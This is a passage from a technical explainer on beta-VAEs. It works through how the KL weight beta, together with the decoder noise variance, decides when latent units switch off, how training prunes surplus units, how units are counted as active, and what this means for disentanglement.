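# How the KL weight in a beta-VAE controls active latent units and disentanglement, and what this means for interpretability

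## What a beta-VAE is and what its KL term charges for

A beta-VAE is a neural network that learns to compress data, usually images, into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the data from that list. It is a variant of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). The only difference is a number, beta, that multiplies the KL term, one of the two terms in the training objective. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, proposed raising beta so that each number in the list would represent one recognisable property of the image, such as an object's position or size. Raising beta also makes the network stop using some of the numbers.

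The beta-VAE is still in use. *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) and the cosmology paper *One latent to fit them all* (2025) both work with its objective. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) treats the VAE and the beta-VAE as special cases of a larger family.

### Encoder, decoder and latent units

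An ordinary autoencoder consists of two trained functions. The encoder takes an input x and returns a code z, which is a list of numbers. The decoder takes z and returns an approximation of x. Each number in the code is called a latent (hidden) unit because the network has to infer it from the pixels in the dataset. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) points out that the encoder maps each input to exactly one code, so the model has no probability distribution over codes from which to draw new ones and generate new images.

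A VAE adds two distributions over the code. Under the prior, p(z), which stays fixed during training, the latent units are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model assumes that data arise by drawing a code z from the prior, then drawing x from p(x|z), a distribution whose parameters the decoder computes. For black-and-white images, for instance, the decoder outputs the probability that each pixel is white.

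The posterior, q(z|x), is the distribution that the encoder assigns to the code for a particular input. For every input and every latent unit, the encoder outputs a mean, mu, and a standard deviation, sigma. (Strictly, this is an approximation. Bayes' rule defines an exact posterior from the prior and the decoder, but computing it requires an integral that is intractable when the decoder is a neural network. "Posterior" below means the encoder's version unless the text says "exact".)

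To get an actual code, the computer draws a random number epsilon from a standard normal distribution for each unit and sets

z = mu + sigma · epsilon

A unit with mu = 1.5 and sigma = 0.1 therefore produces values between 1.4 and 1.6 about two-thirds of the time. Training adjusts the network's weights by following gradients, which can't pass through a bare random draw. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) explains that the formula moves the randomness into epsilon, which does not depend on the weights, so gradients can flow through mu and sigma. More importantly here, the formula also means that whatever number reaches the decoder carries noise of size sigma.

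### The objective

Training a beta-VAE maximises the following quantity, averaged over the dataset:

E[log p(x|z)] − beta · KL(q(z|x) || p(z))

The first part, the reconstruction term, is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original input, averaged over the noisy codes that the encoder might produce for it. In practice, estimating this average takes very little sampling. Kingma and Welling drew one code per input, with batches of 100 inputs. The second part, the KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term, measures how far the posterior lies from the prior. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Both parts are in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

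Setting beta = 1 gives the ordinary VAE, and this value has a justification that the others lack. Write L for the objective at beta = 1. Then for any input,

log p(x) = L + KL(q(z|x) || exact posterior)

The last term can't be negative, so L is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-likelihood of the data under the model. The gap between the two equals the encoder's error in approximating the exact posterior. Raising L therefore tends to improve both the model's fit to the data and the encoder's accuracy.

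When beta is above 1, the objective subtracts more of the KL term, so it is still a lower bound on the log-likelihood, but usually a looser one. When beta is below 1, the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. At beta = 0 only the reconstruction term remains, so the encoder can shrink its noise towards zero and the model can behave much like an ordinary autoencoder. Training with beta = 4 therefore gives up some fit to the data, and some other benefit has to justify that loss.

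### What one unit costs

The prior and the posterior both treat the latent units as independent, so the KL term is a sum with one entry per unit. For normal distributions the entry has an exact formula, which Kingma and Welling derive in an appendix:

KL = ½ (mu² + sigma² − 1 − ln sigma²)

The mu² part grows as the mean moves away from 0. The rest is zero at sigma = 1 and positive everywhere else. As sigma approaches zero, −ln sigma² grows without limit, so a perfectly precise code would have an infinite KL term.

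A unit whose posterior has mu = 0 and sigma = 1 for every input has a KL term of ½ (0 + 1 − 1 − 0) = 0. If a unit instead has sigma = 0.1 and means that vary from image to image with an average square of 0.99, its average KL term is ½ (0.99 + 0.01 − 1 − ln 0.01), or about 2.30 nats. This example uses 0.99 so that the average squared mean and the noise variance add up to 1, the variance of the prior. Whenever they add up to 1, the average KL term is −ln sigma, and each halving of sigma adds about 0.69 nats, or one bit.

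Two further cases help to separate what the means do from what the noise does.

| Mean square of mu | sigma | Average KL (nats) | What the decoder receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Pure noise |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.81 | Nearly the same number for every image |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.50 | A signal about as large as its noise |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 2.30 | A signal about ten times as large as its noise |

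The unit in the top row has zero KL, but it is useless to the decoder. With mu = 0 and sigma = 1, the sampling formula becomes z = epsilon, which is random noise unrelated to the image. The best decoder ignores it, since responding to it would only add random variation to the reconstruction.

A latent unit is useful only if it takes distinguishable values for different images. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each unit as a noisy communication channel whose capacity grows when the means spread further apart or the noise shrinks. Both changes raise the KL term. If two images have means of 0 and 1 and sigma is 1, their posteriors overlap heavily, and a value drawn for one image could easily have come from the other. The decoder's best output is then a compromise between the two images. If sigma is 0.1, the same means are ten standard deviations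 apart and confusion is very rare, but the KL term is much larger.

The KL term can be understood as the length of a message. *Compressing Images by Encoding Their Latent Representations with Relative Entropy Coding* (Flamich, Havasi and Hernández-Lobato, 2020) considers a sender who has an image and a receiver who has the decoder and knows the prior. The sender can transmit any code that is a fair draw from the posterior. Both parties use a shared random seed to generate the same list of draws from the prior. The sender picks an entry, favouring those that are more probable under the posterior than under the prior, and transmits its position in the list. The list needs about e^KL entries, so for a KL of 2.30 nats the message picks out one entry in ten. If a unit's posterior equals the prior, the list has one entry and there is practically nothing to send, because the receiver can draw a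 value from the prior alone.

The KL term therefore penalizes the information that the code carries about the input. Flamich (2025), in *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding*, compares adding noise with the more familiar method of rounding. Rounding discards information by giving many inputs the same code, while noise discards it by making the codes for different inputs overlap. When no information about the input is left, the code is entirely random.

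The KL term can be larger than the amount of information the code carries about the data, though. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) calls the average KL term the rate and shows that it is an upper bound on that information. The unit in the second row of the table has a KL of 1.81 nats but carries no information, because its distribution is the same for every image. Training should tend to remove this kind of excess, since raising sigma to 1 would eliminate all 1.81 nats without losing any information.

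Each nat of KL lowers the objective by beta. The unit in the bottom row therefore lowers it by 2.30 at beta = 1 and by 9.21 at beta = 4, and is worth keeping only if it improves the reconstruction term by at least that much.

### Where beta came from

Higgins and colleagues did not start from a weighted penalty. In their 2017 paper they posed a constrained problem: find the encoder and decoder with the best average reconstruction term, subject to the KL term staying below some limit c. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to attach a multiplier to it, which gives

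E[log p(x|z)] − beta · (KL(q(z|x) || p(z)) − c)

For a given beta, the product beta · c doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it can be dropped to give the beta-VAE objective. In their appendix, they interpret beta as the rate at which the best achievable reconstruction improves as the limit on KL loosens. With beta = 4, allowing a very small extra amount of KL would improve the reconstruction term by four times that amount. Alemi and colleagues reach the same interpretation from rate-distortion theory, where beta is the slope of the trade-off curve between reconstruction error and rate.

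In practice, experimenters choose beta rather than c, and the amount of information follows from that choice. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that the best beta can't be calculated in advance, because the right limit differs between datasets and architectures. They used a beta of 4 for simple two-dimensional shapes, 5 for chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. These values are hard to compare partly because the reconstruction term is a sum over pixels, while the KL term is a sum over latent units. For comparisons, they multiply beta by the number of latent units and divide by the number of input values.

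Other researchers had already put a weight on the KL term, for a nearly opposite purpose. Early in training the decoder makes little use of the code, and the network can get stuck in a state where the posterior equals the prior. Kingma and Welling's 2019 introduction describes the remedy proposed by Bowman and colleagues and by Sønderby and colleagues, which is to start the weight at 0 and raise it slowly to 1 so that the units have time to become useful. The beta-VAE was new in keeping the weight above 1 throughout training.

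The constrained problem allows any non-negative multiplier, so the case for beta > 1 rests on a separate hypothesis. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, drew it from neuroscience, in particular the idea that the visual system reduces redundancy and picks out statistically independent components of its input. A tight limit on information should favour an efficient code, and a prior with independent units should discourage units from duplicating one another. If the images vary in a few independent ways, the argument goes, the most efficient adequate code will give each of them its own unit. This is plausible, but it's a conjecture about what training will find. *L-VAE* (2025) reports that results are highly sensitive to beta and that values below 1 can sometimes do better.

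### Factors, disentanglement and traversals

An example from Burgess and colleagues illustrates the hypothesis. Each image in a dataset contains one blurry white spot on a black canvas, and the images differ only in where the spot sits. The spot's horizontal and vertical positions are the dataset's two generative factors, meaning the properties that someone varied to produce the data.

A representation is disentangled to the degree that each active latent unit responds to one generative factor and is relatively unaffected by the others. Here that would mean one unit for horizontal position and another for vertical position. Higgins and colleagues stress that disentanglement requires more than statistical independence. Suppose one unit encoded the sum of the two coordinates and another their difference. If the coordinates varied independently and equally widely, these units would be uncorrelated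 and would together give the spot's location, but changing either one would move the spot diagonally.

Experimenters usually check for disentanglement with a latent traversal. They encode one image, change a single latent unit in steps from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and decode the code at each step to get a row of images. In a disentangled network, the row for one unit might show the spot sliding smoothly from left to right, and the row for another might show it sliding from top to bottom. Burgess and colleagues found that a network with beta = 150 represented position with two units, and its output changed smoothly as either unit changed. An ordinary VAE spread position over four units. In its traversals, the spot sometimes jumped to a distant place after a small change in the code, and some images contained two spots.

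Before the beta-VAE was introduced, *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) recommended disentangling as many factors as possible while discarding as little information about the data as is practical. A beta-VAE goes against the second part of this advice to achieve the first, because a higher beta increases the penalty on information in the latent code. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that this blurs reconstructions and loses some factors, especially those that change only a few pixels.

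One network in their 2016 paper had ten latent units and beta = 4, and was trained on 737,280 small images of hearts, ovals and squares. After training, two units encoded the shape's position, one its size and two its rotation. The other five matched the prior and carried no information about the image. How does beta determine how many units stay in use, and can a person interpret those units?

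## The value of beta at which a latent unit switches off

If the encoder and decoder are both linear, an exact formula gives the beta at which each latent unit switches off. This linear case shows why raising beta switches units off one after another. The theory is less complete for the nonlinear networks used in practice, but some predictions from the linear case also hold in deeper networks.

The formula depends on the principal directions of the dataset. Each image is a point in a space with one axis per pixel. The first principal direction is the line along which the images vary most, and each later one is the line along which they vary most at right angles to all the earlier ones. The variance of the images along direction j is lambda_j. The decoder outputs a weighted sum of the latent units, and in the model each pixel equals the decoder's output plus normally distributed noise of variance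 s². For now, s² is a constant that the experimenter chooses.

A fully trained network encodes direction j only if

lambda_j > beta · s²

If no unit encodes direction j, the average squared error along it is lambda_j. The first small amount of KL used to encode that direction improves the reconstruction term by lambda_j/s² nats per nat of KL, while the weighted KL penalty grows by beta nats per nat. Encoding the direction therefore improves the objective only if lambda_j/s² is greater than beta. Once the squared error has fallen to e, the next small amount of KL improves the reconstruction term by only e/s² nats per nat, so the network stops adding KL when e = beta · s².

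### Derivation

*Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) gives the best weights of the linear model for any beta. At the best solution, each active unit can encode one principal direction (a later section explains why), so the problem can be solved separately for each direction.

Let x be an image's coordinate along one direction, with mean 0 and variance lambda. The encoder sets the unit's mean to mu = v · x and adds noise with standard deviation sigma. The decoder outputs w · z. Apart from constants, the reconstruction term is the squared error divided by −2s². Flipping the sign of the objective and multiplying by 2s² gives a cost to minimise:

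(1 − wv)² · lambda + w² · sigma² + beta · s² · (v² · lambda + sigma² − 1 − ln sigma²)

The first term is the error from shrinking the signal, the second is the noise that reaches the output, and the third is the KL penalty. Beta and s² appear only as a product, so write T = beta · s². For a given decoder weight w, the best encoder has

v = w / (w² + T) and sigma² = T / (w² + T)

Substituting these values leaves a cost that depends only on w:

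T · [lambda / (w² + T) + ln((w² + T) / T)]

If lambda is larger than T, this loss falls as w² grows from zero and is lowest at w² = lambda − T. If lambda is T or less, the loss rises from the start, so the best weight is w = 0. The encoder formulas then give v = 0 and sigma = 1, so the encoder's distribution for this unit matches the prior.

For an active unit, the solution has these properties:

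- The posterior variance is beta · s² / lambda.
- The average squared mean is 1 − beta · s² / lambda. It adds up to 1 with the posterior variance, so the average KL term is −ln sigma, or ½ ln(lambda / (beta · s²)).
- The expected squared error along the direction is beta · s², however large lambda is.

The error along an inactive direction is lambda, so the error along any direction is the smaller of lambda and beta · s². Information theorists call this allocation reverse water-filling, and for normally distributed data no other code achieves a lower squared error with the same amount of information.

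### A worked example

Suppose the data has five principal directions, with variances 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.3, and the network has five latent units and s² = 0.2. Dividing each variance by s² gives the values of beta at which the units switch off: 50, 25, 10, 5 and 1.5.

| Beta | Beta · s² | KL of each unit (nats) | Active units | Total KL (nats) | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
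| 1 | 0.2 | 1.96, 1.61, 1.15, 0.80, 0.20 | 5 | 5.72 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.26, 0.92, 0.46, 0.11, 0 | 4 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.46, 0.11, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.57 | 11.3 |
| 60 | 12 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.3 |

Raising beta from 1 to 4 removes about 2.97 nats of information. Most of this loss comes from the four units that stay active, which each lose 0.69 nats because quadrupling beta doubles their sigma, making them noisier. The unit that switches off accounts for only 0.20 nats.

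Units also switch off gradually. At beta = 4 the fourth unit counts as active, but its posterior variance is 0.8, close to the prior's 1, and it carries only 0.11 nats. Its KL term shrinks smoothly to zero as beta approaches 5 and remains zero at higher values. Near such a point, the number of units counted as active depends on the cut-off.

The order in which latent units switch off depends only on variance in pixel space. This helps explain why a high beta tends to lose factors that change only a few pixels, even ones that matter to people, such as gaze direction.

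### Beta and noise variance are one setting

The best weights depend on beta and s² only through their product, so a beta-VAE with beta = 4 and s² = 0.2 has the same best weights as an ordinary VAE with s² = 0.8. This also holds for nonlinear networks if the decoder noise is normal and s² is fixed, because the beta-VAE objective is then beta times the objective of an ordinary VAE with noise variance beta · s², plus a constant. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) add in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that, with a suitable learning rate, the individual gradient steps are also the same. Raising beta is therefore like assuming that the pixels are noisier than s² implies, so the model treats more of the variation as noise.

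A reported beta is therefore hard to interpret without s², which many papers leave implicit. Sicks, Korn and Schwaar (2021), in *A Generalised Linear Model Framework for β-Variational Autoencoders*, point out that using a plain squared error as the reconstruction loss implicitly sets s² to ½. If the code averages the squared error over 784 pixels instead of summing it, s² becomes 392. Two experimenters, one summing and the other averaging, could both report beta = 4 with thresholds that differ by a factor of 784.

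The equivalence also helps explain why units switch off. Lucas and colleagues compared the linear VAE with probabilistic PCA, an older statistical model with the same linear decoder but the exact posterior. Fitting probabilistic PCA by maximum likelihood with s² fixed gives the same weights as the linear VAE at beta = 1, including zeros wherever lambda_j is below s². The zeros therefore arise even without the KL term or the evidence lower bound (ELBO) on the log-likelihood, which many researchers had blamed for switching units off. Lucas and colleagues also proved that the VAE objective adds no local maxima that the log-likelihood lacks. In an experiment on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, they fixed s² at the best value for a 50-unit model and then added more principal directions. The log-likelihood rose at first but fell beyond about 200 directions.

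At beta = 1, a weak direction goes unencoded because the assumed noise, with variance s², already accounts for it. A beta above 1 also suppresses directions that would be encoded at beta = 1 with the same s². Wang and Ziyin argue that to recover those directions, one should lower s² rather than beta, because s² has a meaning in the probabilistic model and beta doesn't.

Sicks and colleagues extended the threshold to other kinds of data. For suitably rescaled data, it is beta · phi / F''(0), where phi is a dispersion parameter (s² for normal noise and 1 for the others) and F''(0) measures the curvature of a function that defines the distribution. For black-and-white pixels, undoing the rescaling gives the condition lambda_j > beta/4, as if s² were ¼, the variance of a fair coin flip. For Poisson-distributed counts, the condition is lambda_j > beta.

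These extensions are approximations. For black-and-white pixels, Sicks and colleagues approximate the objective around the point where every pixel is equally likely to be black or white. With a linear decoder, this gives a lower bound on the true objective. The approximation is probably less accurate for images that are mostly black, such as handwritten digits.

### How training prunes a surplus unit

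The threshold explains why a weak direction gets no unit, but not what happens when a network has more units than directions worth encoding. Such a network could, for example, spread three directions over ten units and keep all ten slightly active.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hidden Talents of the Variational Autoencoder*, show why it doesn't. They assume a linear decoder but allow any encoder, solve for the best encoder, and look at the cost that remains. The part that matters here is a sum over units,

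Σ ln(s² + ‖w_j‖²)

where w_j is the column of decoder weights that carries unit j to the pixels, and ‖w_j‖² is its squared length. (Their analysis has beta = 1. For other values, replace s² with beta · s².) The logarithm rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so one long column costs less than two shorter ones that do the same job.

The penalty takes this form because the posterior is usually given a diagonal covariance, which makes the noise in each unit independent of the noise in the others. Suppose two units share the first direction of the worked example at beta = 1, and the decoder uses only their sum. An exact posterior would be precise about the sum and leave the difference as uncertain as under the prior. A diagonal posterior can be precise about the sum only if both units are precise. This makes it precise about the difference too, and the KL term penalizes that precision even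 though the decoder ignores the difference. Splitting this direction evenly over two units lowers the objective by 1.28 nats, of which 1.14 come from the added precision about the difference.

Dai and colleagues prove that any minimum with a diagonal posterior covariance has at most as many non-zero columns as directions that the decoder uses. If the posterior can have a full covariance, equally good solutions exist in which every column is non-zero. Which units stay active is arbitrary. Three directions can occupy ten units in 720 equally good ways, so two training runs may well leave different units active.

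Once a unit's column is zero, its value can't affect the output. The reconstruction term then no longer depends on the unit, so the KL term sets mu to 0 and sigma to 1 for every input. Dai and colleagues also observed pruning in nonlinear networks trained on MNIST.

The KL term's penalty on the means, mu², couldn't switch a unit off by itself. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so it shrinks values without eliminating them. In the derivation above, the best encoder weight is v = w / (w² + T), which is non-zero whenever w is. If the code carried no noise, training could also make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the output. Halving all the means and doubling the decoder weights would cut the penalty to a quarter, and this rescaling could be repeated indefinitely.

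Noise closes this loophole, because larger decoder weights amplify it. Large encoder means now increase the KL term, and large decoder weights increase the reconstruction error. With sigma held fixed, the smallest total penalty for a given overall gain wv is proportional to wv rather than to its square. This penalty has a nonzero slope at zero, so it can push a weak signal all the way to zero.

This also explains why Wang and Ziyin seem to disagree with Dai and colleagues. Wang and Ziyin attribute collapse to the penalty on the means, partly because the threshold stays the same when they fix sigma at its prior value instead of letting the network learn it. But the decoder still receives noise with a standard deviation of 1 in that version. Pruning requires some noise, even though the network doesn't have to learn sigma.

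### Surplus units, training time and dataset size

A surplus unit that doesn't switch off may encode noise. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2023) studies data that contain a hidden pattern of strength rho plus noise of variance eta in every direction. The variance is therefore rho + eta along the pattern and eta everywhere else. Under the threshold rule with s² = 1, the unit for the pattern switches off at beta = rho + eta, and a unit fitted to pure noise switches off at beta = eta.

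They proved this for networks trained by gradient descent on a very large number of input dimensions, using each example once. With one pattern and two latent units, the results were as follows:

- When beta is below eta, one unit encodes the pattern and the surplus unit encodes noise.
- When beta is between eta and rho + eta, only the unit for the pattern stays active.
- When beta is above rho + eta, both units are inactive, and further training doesn't help.

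The decoder recovers the pattern best at beta = eta. Because s² is 1 here, this setting makes beta · s² equal to the true noise variance. An ordinary VAE with the correct s² would do equally well, so the result is not evidence for using beta > 1 when s² is already right.

Ichikawa and Hukushima found that at larger values of beta still below the threshold, the error barely changes during a long plateau before the network learns the pattern. The stability analysis by Lucas and colleagues suggests why. When a decoder column is near zero, it grows along direction j at a rate proportional to lambda_j / (beta · s²) − 1, which is tiny just below the switch-off point. A unit that looks inactive after a short run may therefore become active with more training. With a surplus unit, convergence is also very slow at beta = eta, the setting that eventually gives the best result.

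Raising beta gradually from 0 during training doesn't change which units are active in the end. Sicks and colleagues conclude that the final beta determines how many units are active, provided training lasts long enough and doesn't get stuck. Ichikawa and Hukushima agree for the linear model. They also found that a well-chosen schedule speeds up learning and a very slow one delays it.

In a companion paper on limited data, *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (2023; journal version 2025), Ichikawa and Hukushima used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but isn't rigorous. With unlimited data they recover the formula above, with a rate of ½ ln((rho + eta)/beta). With limited data, the network finds the pattern only once it has enough examples per input dimension, and the number required grows with beta. Past beta = rho + eta no amount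 of data is enough, which they call "inevitable posterior collapse". The best beta also depends on the amount of data. In their example, the best beta was 1 with unlimited data, but a beta of 1.5 did better than 1 when there were between 1 and about 2.6 examples per dimension.

### When the network learns the noise variance

Some implementations train s² together with the weights. At the optimum, the learned s² equals the average squared error per pixel. This creates a feedback loop in which a higher beta increases the error, the larger error increases s², and the larger s² raises the threshold beta · s² further.

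Sicks and colleagues give a formula for the learned s² in a linear network whose k latent units are all active. It is the total variance of the unencoded directions divided by (d − beta · k), where d is the number of input dimensions. The denominator reaches zero at beta = d/k, so the formula is valid only below that value, and some units may switch off at a smaller beta. The next table applies the same reasoning to the five-direction example, with three latent units.

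| Beta | Learned s² | Beta · s² | Active units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.65 | 2.48 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.77 | 5.53 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.66 | 10.98 | 0 |

In this example, the last unit stays active until beta = 50 when s² is fixed at 0.2, but switches off at about beta = 2.7 when s² is learned.

The table helps explain a disagreement in the literature. Lucas and colleagues concluded that the network must learn s² to make full use of its latent units. Wang and Ziyin replied that collapse can occur whether or not the network learns s². Lucas and colleagues analysed beta = 1, where the learned s² is the average variance of the directions left out. That average is below the variance of any encoded direction (unless all the variances are equal), so every unit stays active. Wang and Ziyin allowed any beta, and when beta is above 1, learning s² no longer guarantees that every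 unit stays active.

### What carries over to nonlinear networks

One part of the linear solution has an exact nonlinear counterpart. Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, uses an identity for the best posterior of a VAE with normal decoder noise. For a single unit it reads

1/sigma² = 1 + (average squared sensitivity of the decoder − a curvature correction) / (beta · s²)

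The sensitivity is how much the output changes per unit change in z, and the curvature correction is zero for a linear decoder. If the decoder ignores a unit, both quantities are zero and sigma is 1, the prior's standard deviation, even in a nonlinear network. But the identity doesn't determine which units the decoder will ignore, so it doesn't give the beta at which a unit switches off.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a partial result for complete collapse, where all units are inactive, in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*. If beta · s² exceeds the largest lambda_j, no small change to the encoder and decoder from that state improves the objective. This criterion is the same as in the linear case because the linear part governs small departures from a constant output.

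Their experiments fit the prediction. On eight-dimensional normal data with a largest variance of 1, the KL of a network with two hidden layers in both encoder and decoder fell to zero at about s² = 1. At s² = 0.5, the linear formula gives 1.09 nats and the curve fitted to their measurements gives 1.11. This is an easy test because nonlinearity helps little on normally distributed data. Images are a harder test, and on Fashion-MNIST clothing images, preprocessed so that the largest variance was 22.15, a convolutional network with s² = 1 collapsed at a beta of about 22.

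However, the argument only concerns small changes, and a completely different code may still be better. Suppose the data consist of 32 equally common points, all the same distance apart. The variance along any single direction is then at most 1/31 of the total. If beta · s² is just above this maximum, the criterion predicts a stable collapse. Yet five units with means of −1 or +1 and sigma = 0.25 can label the 32 points almost perfectly. Their combined KL term of about 7.1 nats adds 7.1 · beta to the loss, while better reconstruction lowers it by about 15.5 · beta. The collapsed network is therefore stuck at a poor solution, and a network that starts with a good code would raise its loss by collapsing.

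There is no comparable result for units switching off one at a time. In Li and colleagues' plots, the latent variances seem to reach 1 at different noise levels, which suggests that each unit has its own threshold, but they leave this as a conjecture.

The number of active units is also harder to predict with a nonlinear decoder. Sicks and colleagues trained networks with 40 latent units on MNIST at six values of beta from 1 to 20. They measured how much each unit's mean varied across images, compared this with the linear prediction, 1 − beta · s² / lambda_j, and scored the mismatch from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. With a linear decoder, the mismatch was 0.05 or less at every beta except 1, where it was 0.24. With a nonlinear decoder, it reached 0.55 at beta = 10 because the network used fewer units than predicted. At beta = 20, every unit was inactive with both decoders, as predicted.

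A VAE with a nonlinear decoder should have fewer active units than the linear formula predicts. In the dataset of white spots described earlier, moving the spot changes the image along many principal directions, but a nonlinear decoder can draw it from only two numbers. Sicks and colleagues therefore recommend using the linear formula as a lower estimate of how many units will be inactive.

Lucas and colleagues tested the effect of s² in deep networks, with 200 latent units for MNIST and 500 for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They counted a unit as collapsed if its KL term was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images. Beta was 1 throughout, but by the equivalence above, fixing s² at 10 is the same as using beta = 10 with s² = 1. The table shows the percentage of collapsed units, averaged over five runs.

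| Fixed or starting s² | MNIST, s² fixed | MNIST, s² learned | CelebA, s² fixed | CelebA, s² learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90 | 74 | 81 | 53 |
| 1 | 27 | 48 | 3 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 29 | 33 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

When s² is fixed, more noise leads to more inactive units on MNIST, as the linear model predicts. The CelebA results mostly follow the same pattern, but s² = 0.1 left many more units inactive than s² = 1, which is inconsistent with any threshold of the form beta · s². The results for learned s² depart further from the theory. On MNIST, the learned values all ended between 1.18 and 1.32, yet the share of collapsed units ranged from 23% to 74% depending on the starting value of s². In the linear model, the starting value does not affect the optimum. Lucas and colleagues suspect that deep networks get stuck in local optima, where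 units that switched off early in training stay off even after s² has fallen.

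## How active units are counted, and other reasons units fall silent

Lucas and colleagues counted a unit as collapsed if its KL term was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images. Other researchers use different rules, so the same trained network can have different counts of active units. The choice of rule matters most for weak units near their switch-off point and for units that respond to only some images.

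### Tests of activity

A widely used test comes from *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2015). It computes each unit's posterior mean, mu, for every image and counts the unit as active if the variance of those means across the dataset is above 0.01. Burda and colleagues gave two reasons for trusting this cut-off. The variances fell into two widely separated groups in every case they examined, so a slightly different cut-off would give much the same count. Deleting all the inactive units also changed the log-likelihood of test images by less than 0.06 nats.

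The gap between the groups can be very large. Asperti (2018), in *Sparsity in Variational Autoencoders*, trained a VAE with 16 latent units on images of one to three white tiles on a black background. Eight units had variances below 0.0002, and the other eight were at about 0.8 or more.

Two other tests account for the encoder's noise. One averages a unit's KL term over the images, and the other averages its posterior variance, sigma², which should be near 0 for an active unit and near 1 for an inactive one.

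In a well-trained VAE these tests mostly agree, and Asperti explains why. The encoder can multiply a unit's means and noise by a constant, and the decoder can divide by it, without changing the reconstruction. Training can therefore adjust the constant to minimize the KL term. At the minimum, the average squared mean and the average posterior variance add up to 1. Asperti found an average sum of 0.997 over the 32 units of two trained networks.

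This makes it possible to compare cut-offs. If sigma is the same for every image and the means have variance A, the KL term is −½ ln(1 − A).

| Cut-off for the variance of the means | Used by | Equivalent KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | Burda and colleagues | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | Yeung, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Tackling Over-pruning in Variational Autoencoders* | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* | 0.144 |

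In the linear example with five directions, the fourth unit's means have a variance of 0.2 at beta = 4, so it counts as active under the cut-offs of 0.01 and 0.02 but inactive under 0.25.

The tests can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the cut-off. A unit with sigma = 0.1 and the same mean for every image carries no information, but the KL and posterior-variance tests both count it as active. The variance-of-means test correctly counts it as inactive. This disagreement is mainly a problem early in training or in models that fix sigma in advance.

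Some tests also count a unit as inactive when it encodes a rare feature. Suppose a unit's posterior has a mean near 1 and sigma = 0.1 for one image in 200, and matches the prior for the rest. The variance of its means is about 0.005, so Burda and colleagues' test counts it as inactive. So does Lucas and colleagues' rule, because the KL term is negligible for 99.5% of images. But the unit's average KL is about 0.0115 nats, so a cut-off of 0.01 on the average would count it as active.

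Averages also hide units that switch on and off. Suppose one unit has sigma² = 0.01 for half the images and matches the prior for the rest, while another has sigma² = 0.505 for every image. Both can have the same average posterior variance (0.505) and the same variance of means (0.495), but their average KL terms are 1.15 and 0.34 nats, respectively. Telling them apart reliably requires checking how sigma varies from image to image.

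All of these tests examine the encoder. To test whether the decoder uses a unit, one can measure the length of the column of first-layer decoder weights that multiplies it. With a linear decoder, the squared length is exactly lambda_j − beta · s² for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. In a deep decoder, a unit whose column is all zeros still has no effect, but a unit with a non-zero column may have no effect either, because later layers can cancel its contribution. The length also has no fixed scale, because in many networks halving the first layer's weights and doubling the next layer's leaves the output unchanged.

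A more direct check is to set the unit to zero and measure how much the reconstruction error rises, which Asperti calls the reconstruction gain. This can undercount too, because if two units carry the same information, removing either one may raise the error only slightly.

### The polarised regime and mixed units

Rolínek and colleagues gave a formal definition of the state in which units separate cleanly. A VAE is in a polarised regime if its latent units divide into an active set and a passive (inactive) set such that:

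- for every passive unit, mu² is much smaller than 1 and sigma² is approximately 1;
- for every active unit, sigma² is much smaller than 1;
- the decoder ignores the passive units, meaning that the derivative of its output with respect to each of them is zero.

In this regime the KL term simplifies to ½ (mu² − ln sigma² − 1) per active unit, because passive units contribute nothing and sigma² is negligible next to −ln sigma² for active ones. Rolínek and colleagues needed this simplification for a proof about how active units align with the data, and they checked it on five datasets. The simplified KL came within 3% of the true value early in training and stayed there for the remaining 90.6% to 99.9% of training time, depending on the dataset and the number of latent units.

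The linear theory does not guarantee this. In the five-direction example at beta = 4, the active units have posterior variances of 0.08, 0.16, 0.4 and 0.8, and the simplified formula is off by about 26%. Researchers often observe the polarised regime in trained networks, but Rolínek and colleagues note that it may require a suitable beta.

Their definition also has no place for a unit that is active for some images only. Bonheme and Grzes (2023), in *Be More Active!*, added a third class. Their rules use each unit's mean and variance over the whole dataset:

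- An active unit has an average posterior variance far below 1.
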